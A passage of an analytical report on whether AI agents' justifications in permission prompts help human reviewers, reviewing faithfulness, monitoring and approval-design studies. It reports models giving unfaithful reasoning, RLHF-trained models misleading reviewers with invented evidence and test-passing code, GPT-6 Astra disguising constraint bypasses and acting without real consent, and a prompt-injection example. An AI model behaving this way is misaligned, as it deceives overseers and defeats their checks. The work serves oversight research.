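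The results also vary with the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. In other cases, a model keeps producing reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. A capable agent probably needs little reasoning to decide to delete a branch, so its justification for a routine command may be among the least faithful things it writes. This is an inference, because none of these studies tested permission prompts.

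### Are the newest models more candid?

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with a broader set of planted influences. A monitor model had to judge whether a hint or another planted change had affected Astra's answer. The monitor did worse with Astra's reasoning traces than with those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra's traces were shorter and sometimes nearly empty. Among longer traces, the gap closed on several tests but not all. On health questions involving a patient's opinion, the planted change shifted Astra's answers, while the traces contained what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale".

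Astra's final answers to those same questions were more candid than Sol's, citing the planted influence more often. Other models have shown the opposite pattern. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that, in open-weight reasoning models, a keyword search found acknowledgements of hints in 87.5% of the private reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. The reason in a permission prompt is comparable to an answer, since the model writes it for the user. A reviewer who doesn't know the model can't assume that the reason is either more or less candid than the trace.

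*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what the three leading American developers publish about how faithful and monitorable their models' reasoning is. Anthropic's reports consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, but says its reasoning is still legible and informative. None of the three companies publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and each measures different things, so readers can't use the published figures to tell which company's models explain themselves most faithfully.

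### Explanations as predictions

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps somebody predict what the model will do in a similar case. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models short profiles, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a slightly different profile, with and without the explanation.

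The explanations improved these predictions for all 18 models. To measure the improvement, Mayne and colleagues used the share of the possible gain that the explanation delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain ranged from 11% to 37%. If predictors are right 70% of the time without an explanation, a gain of one-third eliminates a third of their errors, which raises their accuracy to 80%.

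A faithful account of the agent's rule helps a reviewer anticipate the agent's next request more than it helps them judge the current one. If an agent explains that it deletes branches with no commits in the past 90 days, the reviewer can predict which branch it will choose next and object to the rule. The rule may still be bad even if the agent reports it faithfully.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it swerved. A user who approved the first choice because of that principle would have wrongly expected the model to stay on course again.

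Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of themselves were more useful than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. They take this as a sign that a model knows some things about itself that outsiders don't. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such sign. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model's predictions about itself were no better than the other model's predictions about it.

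These results may be compatible. A model that associates age with heart disease will tend to mention age when it explains a diagnosis, and will also respond to the next patient's age. Its explanation can then predict its behaviour even if the model observes nothing about itself. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so neither settles whether models have privileged self-knowledge.

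Karvonen and colleagues also used an experiment to test what caused a model's mistake. In 26 of 30 attempts, the model Gemma said that a short function produced random numbers from 2 to 9, when the range was actually 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts. This is good evidence that the names misled the model, and it doesn't rely on Gemma's own account. The researchers also trained models to explain their own behaviour. These explanations helped weaker AI predictors but misled stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

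### What happens when approval is the reward?

Developers train language models partly on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. When people approve of wrong outputs that look right, the training rewards those too.

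Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people accepted wrong outputs from two models before and after training. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run and test. The table shows the acceptance rates for problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

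| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on people's judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness hardly changed. The reviewers spent about as long on each output as before, or slightly longer, so they weren't trying less hard. When the researchers instead rewarded the models for being correct, the wrong outputs misled people far less. This suggests that the flawed reward was responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

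The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent than the untrained model's, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs were harder to read and better at passing the simple tests that reviewers write. In one example, its program passed every test the reviewers tried but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set.

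One limit of the experiment is that the reward for programs was a stand-in for human approval, though it agreed with the reviewers almost as well as they agreed with each other. Both models were also small by today's standards, and developers now do much more training on tasks that a computer can mark, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models. The result is best read as showing that ordinary approval training *can* make wrong outputs more acceptable to reviewers without anyone intending it.

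Researchers have since studied the same kind of pressure on reasoning traces. Davies and Bearman explain that penalising a model for particular content in its trace can teach it to hide bad intentions while the behaviour continues. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's traces. Even so, on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, whereas Sol more openly described bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard this as necessarily deliberate concealment, and it hasn't traced the change to approval training. But a developer that avoids putting direct pressure on the trace may still train the model on text that users see, including the reasons in permission prompts.

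Approval could shape those reasons without any planning by the model. For example, an agent might add "this is safe and reversible" to 10% of its requests, and reviewers might approve 92% of requests with the assurance and 86% of those without it. If the developer repeatedly trains the agent to produce more requests like the approved ones, each round multiplies the odds of seeing the assurance by 0.92/0.86. Its share then rises from 10% to 30% after 20 rounds and 76% after 50, even if the commands become no safer.

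Discarding requests that later turned out to be harmful wouldn't necessarily correct this. If harmful commands are equally common among approved requests with and without the assurance, the developer would remove the same proportion of each, and the assurance would keep spreading. The developer would have to check whether the assurance was true.

Some steps in this argument have better support than others:

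| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reviewers approve many dangerous requests | Measured: Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the planted commands |
| Some wordings win more approval than others | Measured for phone permissions, where a privacy promise raised approval; inferred for AI agents |
| A developer uses approvals as a reward | Common for chatbot answers; an assumption for permission prompts |
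| Training spreads whatever wins approval, without making the actions safer | Wen and colleagues measured a similar effect for answers and programs; inferred for permission prompts |

If this process happens, it should favour misleading justifications more than placebic ones. Android users approved location requests with an empty reason no more often than requests without one, and training can't select for wording that doesn't affect approval. An unsupported promise of safety seems more likely to win approval. Empty reasons might persist anyway, because they are easy to write and the reward doesn't penalise them.

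### What an unreliable account is still good for

A statement of intent can be useful even if the reviewer never verifies it, because the reviewer can compare it with what they wanted. For example, the user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" meant only the copies on their own machine. If the agent had written "I will delete these twelve branches from the shared server because their names match the pattern", the user could have spotted the misunderstanding, even though the agent was unaware of it. A placebic justification such as "This is needed to clean up the branches" would have hidden it.

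A model's explanation can be much stronger evidence of harm than of safety. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of cases are harmful, and that the model's account contains something alarming in 60% of harmful cases and 2% of harmless ones. An alarming remark then raises the probability of harm from 2% to 38%, while its absence lowers it only to 0.8%. If the model becomes less candid, so that alarming remarks appear in only 20% of harmful cases, their absence lowers the probability only to 1.6%. A monitor that reads these accounts can still catch some misbehaviour even when the absence of alarming remarks provides little reassurance.

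In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read a model's reasoning traces did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and answers. OpenAI has also said that its trace monitoring, had it been running, would probably have caught the hacking incident involving its agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is the company's own judgment about a hypothetical, but it concerns a real incident rather than a laboratory test.

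The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises where some ways of succeeding were off limits. Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its trace showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. A reviewer who read only the requests would have seen Astra ask before acting, but would have missed this evidence that it recognised nobody had agreed.

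A written account also leaves a record. If a branch disappears, an investigator can compare the stated reason with the project's history, and an agent that repeatedly gives false reasons becomes easier to identify. The investigator may have hours to do this, whereas Hossain's volunteers spent a median of 16 seconds on a conventional prompt.

An honest explanation can also fail for lack of time. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) models an explanation as a search for a concept that both parties already understand and that leads to the new one. In the simplest case, an explainer with N concepts, K of which the listener shares, needs N/(K + 1) attempts on average. With 1,000 concepts, that is 100 attempts if nine are shared and ten if 99 are. Both sides may sensibly give up before finding a connection, and the listener must then decide whether to trust the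 explainer.

These numbers are too pessimistic for an agent that knows its user, because a good explainer wouldn't search at random. But the model does show how an honest agent with a sound reason could still give a placebic justification. The agent might be unable to convey that reason in one line to a person who has never heard of a merge. The reviewer would see the same empty sentence if the agent had no good reason.

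### What does the law expect of the reviewer?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A coding agent that tidies up branches would usually not count as high-risk.

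Article 14, as adopted in 2024, also addresses automation bias by name. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". This is a modest requirement, because a reviewer trained to recognize automation bias can still approve the fiftieth prompt without reading it.

The wording covers reliance on the output but doesn't separately mention reliance on the reasons that come with it. Article 14 presents tools for interpreting a system mainly as aids to the overseer. That is fair for an informative justification, but a placebic one could make reviewers feel they had interpreted the output when they had learned nothing about it, as seems to have happened with the nutrition app.

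Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU amending law that came into force in July, postponed it. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Leaseurope, a European industry federation, gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products.

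Once it applies, Article 14 will not set a minimum share of bad outputs that an overseer must catch. A company might argue that it complied by warning its reviewers about automation bias and giving them a stop button. A regulator could reply that people must be able to oversee the system "effectively", and ask how many harmful outputs the reviewers had stopped.

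## Which approval designs make reviewers check?

The number of harmful actions reviewers stop depends partly on what the approval prompt shows them and what they have to do before answering. Researchers have tested several ways of changing both, but few of these tests included an agent's stated reasons. They are therefore better evidence on how to make reviewers check than on how to keep empty reasons from swaying them.

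### Stating the consequence

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that anything is wrong, even if the agent adds "because the auditor needs this file".

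Hossain and colleagues use this example to introduce a prompt called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the user's original instruction, names the exact file and recipient, and describes the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one. Here, it states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the pending step would send it to the auditor. Reviewers can open the recorded events behind this statement, but they have to decide for themselves whether the action breaks the user's rule. The software works from a record of the commands the agent ran and never uses the agent's description of them, so the agent can't insert a placebic justification into the prompt.

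Twenty volunteers used each of four prompts. The d′ figures follow from the published approval rates.

| What reviewers saw | Harmful approved (of 120) | Harmless approved (of 120) | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 | 110 | 1.3 | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 52 | 108 | 1.4 | 23 s |
| Details, instructions and full log | 39 | 105 | 1.6 | 39 s |
| Consequence statement | 29 | 103 | 1.8 | 33 s |

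Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The last two prompts contained the same facts, so the difference between them shows the effect of arranging those facts around the consequence. After adjustment, reviewers with the consequence statement approved harmful requests at a rate 7.9 percentage points lower, but the 95% interval runs from 20 points lower to 4 points higher. They also decided about five seconds faster and found the prompt about as demanding as the log.

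The statement didn't help when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either prompt, perhaps because one sentence leaves out too much of the chain.

A consequence statement also has to be correct. In a separate test, the monitoring software detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. The study with volunteers assumed that the statements were correct, so it doesn't show whether reviewers would catch a wrong one.

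### Putting the evidence in the window

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people reviewed an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, they saw the verdict and a certainty score, and could click to open the two documents the AI had used. They then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research.

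Two groups also read an explanation based on the documents. The third group read a sentence such as "The AI system has judged this claim to be False, with 31% certainty". Warren and colleagues call this the no-explanation group, but the sentence is a placebic justification because it only repeats the verdict and score already on the screen.

| Text shown | Opened all the evidence | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Usefulness (1–7) |
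|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restated verdict | 83% | 73% | 36% | 4.7 |
| Explanation of the verdict | 57% | 76% | 39% | 5.1 |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 55% | 71% | 32% | 5.0 |

People with real explanations opened less of the evidence, but this didn't clearly change their decisions. How often people used the AI's verdicts didn't differ significantly between groups, and d′ comes to about 1.0 in every group. The explanations quoted or summarised the documents, so reading them may have been a reasonable substitute for opening the documents. It is harder to explain why people rated an empty sentence almost as useful as a real explanation. Every group saw some kind of text, so the study can't show whether the empty sentence raised acceptance.

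People who often used the evidence tended to trust the AI less (a correlation of −0.29), while those who often used the explanations tended to trust it more (0.26). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check", which suggests that distrust led to checking. But people could also have lost trust after finding mistakes in the evidence. In either case, a drop in trust ratings after adding evidence doesn't mean the design has failed.

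About two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, while Ding's readers checked the citations in only a tenth of the answers that had them. It probably helped that participants had the documents in the same window, had up to five minutes per claim, and had judging the AI as their task. A programmer in the middle of other work doesn't have that much time and isn't there to judge the AI.

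An approval design can show reviewers more of an AI's workings without giving them evidence about whether its advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI. Some participants also saw two separate AI verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not these verdicts agreed. Agreement between the verdicts therefore gave no information about whether the advice was right, just as a placebic justification gives no information about whether to approve an action.

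Participants treated agreement between the verdicts as informative, although it wasn't. Seeing the separate verdicts raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered the rate at which people overrode wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. The extra acceptance came from cars on which the verdicts agreed, and d′, which measures how well people told right advice from wrong, stayed at about 0.3. This is good evidence that an uninformative signal can make people accept more wrong answers. But agreement between two sources usually is informative, so participants had more reason to trust it than someone persuaded by "this is needed to complete the task" would have.

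### The branch request, rewritten

The agent that asked to delete a branch while fixing a bug could use a prompt based on both ideas. The software around the agent would fill in each line by running Git commands, so the agent couldn't write any of it. The last row shows the old placebic reason for comparison.

| Line in the prompt | If the work is in `main` | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| You asked for | "Fix the date bug on the invoice page" | The same |
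| Command | `git branch -D old-invoices` | The same |
| Work missing from `main` | None | 3 commits, the latest from Tuesday |
| Check | `git log main..old-invoices` lists nothing | It lists the 3 commits |
| Undo | Possible at any time | Possible until Git clears out unused commits |
| Old reason | "Because this is needed to complete the task" | The same |

The third line contains the fact that matters, and the reviewer could run the check beneath it with one click. Naming `main` also avoids the problem of a branch merged only into a scratch branch. The top two lines let even a reviewer who doesn't know Git wonder why fixing a date requires deleting anything.

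The check would wrongly report missing work for teams that squash a branch's commits into a single new one when they merge. It also can't show whether a colleague still wants the branch. For this command, it might be better not to ask the programmer at all and to let the agent use only Git's ordinary delete command, which normally refuses to remove unmerged work.

### Making reviewers think first

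Other designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, give reviewers the same information but change what they have to do. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

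| When the AI was wrong | Chose the AI's ingredient | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance, though people still did much better without the AI on the questions it got wrong. Across all questions, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without forcing. These averages imply that accuracy on the questions the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67% with forcing, which cancelled most of the gain on the questions it got wrong.

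People rated the forcing designs as more complex, and a 30-second wait on each of 100 permission prompts would add 50 minutes to a day. Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that the benefits went mostly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, which was true of the full task, including choosing the best replacement. But when the AI was wrong, both groups improved about equally at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy such thinking and from 9% to 26% among the rest.

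*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports an experiment that recruited 400 people to test milder designs on advice from GPT-4o. In one group, every answer ended with the same reminder to verify the information. On logic questions from a law school entrance test, people who saw the reminder switched to wrong advice 44% of the time, compared with 56% for people who didn't. They followed right advice slightly more often (71% against 66%).

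This reminder is an empty warning because it appeared under right and wrong answers alike and gave readers no information about whether a particular answer was right. It may have worked by prompting them to look again, which an empty reason might discourage. But it didn't significantly improve how people used the advice when estimating the number of beans in a jar, and the researchers acknowledge that such reminders may stop working as people get used to them.

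A pause could last longer if it came less often. In one experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), people answering science questions had to wait ten seconds before deciding, but only when they had just rated their trust in the AI above 8 out of 10. This made them follow wrong advice less often. Doctors in the same paper accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower, which is a reason to concentrate pauses on moments of high trust. The science-question experiment had no group that always paused, so it can't show that pausing selectively is better than pausing every time. The software would also need a way to detect high trust. Participants reported their trust after every question, because the researchers couldn't predict it well enough from people's behaviour.

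Another option is to ask reviewers a question. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI plans for five writing tasks and planted an error in three of the plans. Before giving their final feedback, some participants had to identify an assumption behind one step of the plan. Others had to say what would happen if the most critical step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

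People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who answered the "what if" question missed the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but the people who looked for assumptions did not do significantly better than the group that clicked "Proceed". Participants still found the "what if" question more helpful.

(The paper's adjusted analysis seems to contradict this, because it gives the assumptions group lower odds of accurate feedback than the "Proceed" group. But it also has people doing better on plans with errors than on plans without them, when the raw results show the opposite. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had counted mistakes as successes. As published, it is hard to rely on either version.)

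Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites evidence that forcing can worsen automation bias in some settings.

### Asking less often

If a filter removes mainly harmless requests, the reviewer has more time for each remaining one, and a larger share of them are harmful. In the earlier calculation, a reviewer who minimises mistakes should block only 3% of harmful requests when one request in 50 is harmful. If a filter removes nine-tenths of the harmless requests and none of the harmful ones, about one in six of the remaining requests is harmful, and the same reviewer should block 38% of the harmful ones.

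Real people may not respond this way. In Yan's experiment, neither a model that filtered out harmless actions nor rules written by the users made people stricter about the excessive actions that remained.

The choice of which requests to remove also matters. In Anthropic's design for Claude Code, the agent can read and search files without review. It can also edit files inside the project, because version control lets the user inspect those changes later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to an automated reviewer. When a user switches to this mode, the software drops any broad rules they have written, such as one allowing any Python script.

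That leaves people to review plans and irreversible actions. Plans are worth reviewing because they come once per task, before the reviewer has clicked through 50 prompts, and the user knows better than any software what they wanted. But approving a plan to "tidy the repository" shouldn't count as approving every deletion that follows. The plan should list what the agent will delete or send, and the agent should have to ask again if that list changes.

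Designers can also make fewer actions irreversible. An agent could put a permanent tag on a branch's last commit before deleting the branch, which takes a fraction of a second and keeps the work. In the cost model, this lowers the loss from a bad approval, so the programmer has less need to check.

### What an automated reviewer should see

Anthropic's automated reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. The software strips out everything the agent has written to the user, its descriptions of commands, and the output of earlier commands. Anthropic removes the messages and descriptions so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by asserting that "this target is definitely agent-owned". It removes the output to keep out instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page.

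The company also tried showing the reviewer the agent's messages and the command output, and the reviewer did worse on real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Because the test added both kinds of text at once, it doesn't show how much of the decline came from the agent's explanations. When the reviewer saw only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

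With the final arrangement, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary commands and let through 17% of 52 that had gone too far. With so few cases, the true figure for the second group could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The reviewer later blocked 89% of the dangerous commands planted for Anthropic's testers. It never saw the agent's justifications, but in most of the misses the company examined, it supplied a bad one itself. It identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, when one user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

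Hiding the explanations deprives the reviewer of some information. If an agent wants to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Needless refusals aren't very disruptive, though, because the agent receives the reason for the refusal and tries a safer method. A person gets involved only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

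Hossain and colleagues' monitor also ignores the agent's account. When it could block actions by itself, one agent carried out harmful actions in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, and completed 100 legitimate tasks, down from 104. But when some of the records it relied on were missing, the monitor caught only 64% of violations that depended on earlier steps, and blocking every uncertain case cut the share of legitimate tasks completed to 77%.

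Nobody appears to have tested whether human reviewers would also do better without the agent's explanation. Hiding it would remove placebic and misleading justifications, but also honest statements of intent that can expose a misunderstanding. One compromise is to show the recorded facts first and the agent's explanation only if the reviewer clicks to see it.

### Testing reviewers with planted requests

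A company can't tell whether any of these designs works if it counts only approvals. Airports address the same problem with threat image projection, in which X-ray machines insert a realistic image of a gun or bomb into the picture of an ordinary bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that screeners get a message when they find the false threat, when they miss it, and when they raise an alarm but the machine hasn't inserted one. The machine therefore measures performance and gives screeners feedback that real threats are too rare to provide.

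Britain regulates the use of threat image projection for cabin baggage. According to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, the company creates and manages the items shown in the images and checks the resulting libraries for the aviation authorities. This matters because screeners could learn to recognise crude fakes without getting better at finding weapons.

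A company could test reviewers of AI agents in much the same way by occasionally showing them a dangerous command that the software will never run. Anthropic did this once per tester, but a company could do it routinely. The company would also have to record when reviewers refuse harmless requests.

At two planted requests a day, a reviewer would see 20 in two weeks. If they blocked ten, their true blocking rate could be from about 30% to 70%, so it would take months to score one person fairly. A team of 50 would produce 1,000 decisions in the same two weeks, which is enough to learn something about the prompt.

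The same system could measure the placebic effect. Unlike bags, permission prompts can include reasons, so the software could randomly give half of the planted requests an empty reason and the other half none. The harmless requests would need the same random split. If reviewers approved about half of the planted requests, 1,000 decisions would be enough to estimate the difference in approval rates to within roughly 6 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if individual reviewers differ a lot.

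### What does more checking cost?

Many of these designs lower overreliance partly by making people refuse more often, whether the AI is right or wrong. The table compares some of them with the alternative tested in the same study, using d′ calculated from the published rates.

| Change | Wrong or harmful accepted | Right or harmless accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description to consequence statement (Hossain and colleagues) | 55% to 24% | 92% to 86% | 1.3 to 1.8 |
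| Reminder to verify (*To Rely or Not to Rely?*) | 56% to 44% | 66% to 71% | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Uncertain words highlighted (*To Rely or Not to Rely?*) | 56% to 38% | 66% to 52% | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Final answer withheld (*To Rely or Not to Rely?*) | 56% to 37% | 66% to 58% | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Separate AI verdicts shown (Mishra and colleagues) | 58% to 64% | 70% to 75% | 0.3 to 0.3 |

Highlighting shows the problem most clearly because it cut acceptance of wrong advice by 18 points but also cut acceptance of right advice by 14. A study that reported only overreliance would have made highlighting look better than the simple reminder. The estimated changes in d′ are imprecise, with a margin of about half a point either way in every row except the last, so even the consequence statement may have improved discrimination very little.

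More caution can still be worthwhile if a bad approval does enough harm. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests are harmful and reviewers approve at the rates Hossain and colleagues measured. Replacing the short description with the consequence statement would stop about six more harmful actions per 1,000 requests, but it would also cause 57 more needless refusals and add 4.7 hours of reviewing. If each needless refusal wastes five minutes and time costs $60 an hour, stopping each additional harmful action costs about $90.

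If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, the cost rises to about $1,900 for each harmful action stopped. The real figure would probably be higher, because half of the requests in the study were harmful. The fuller prompt would then not be worth using to prevent a $1,000 loss, but it could still make sense for the few requests that an automated reviewer has flagged or that could cause much larger losses.
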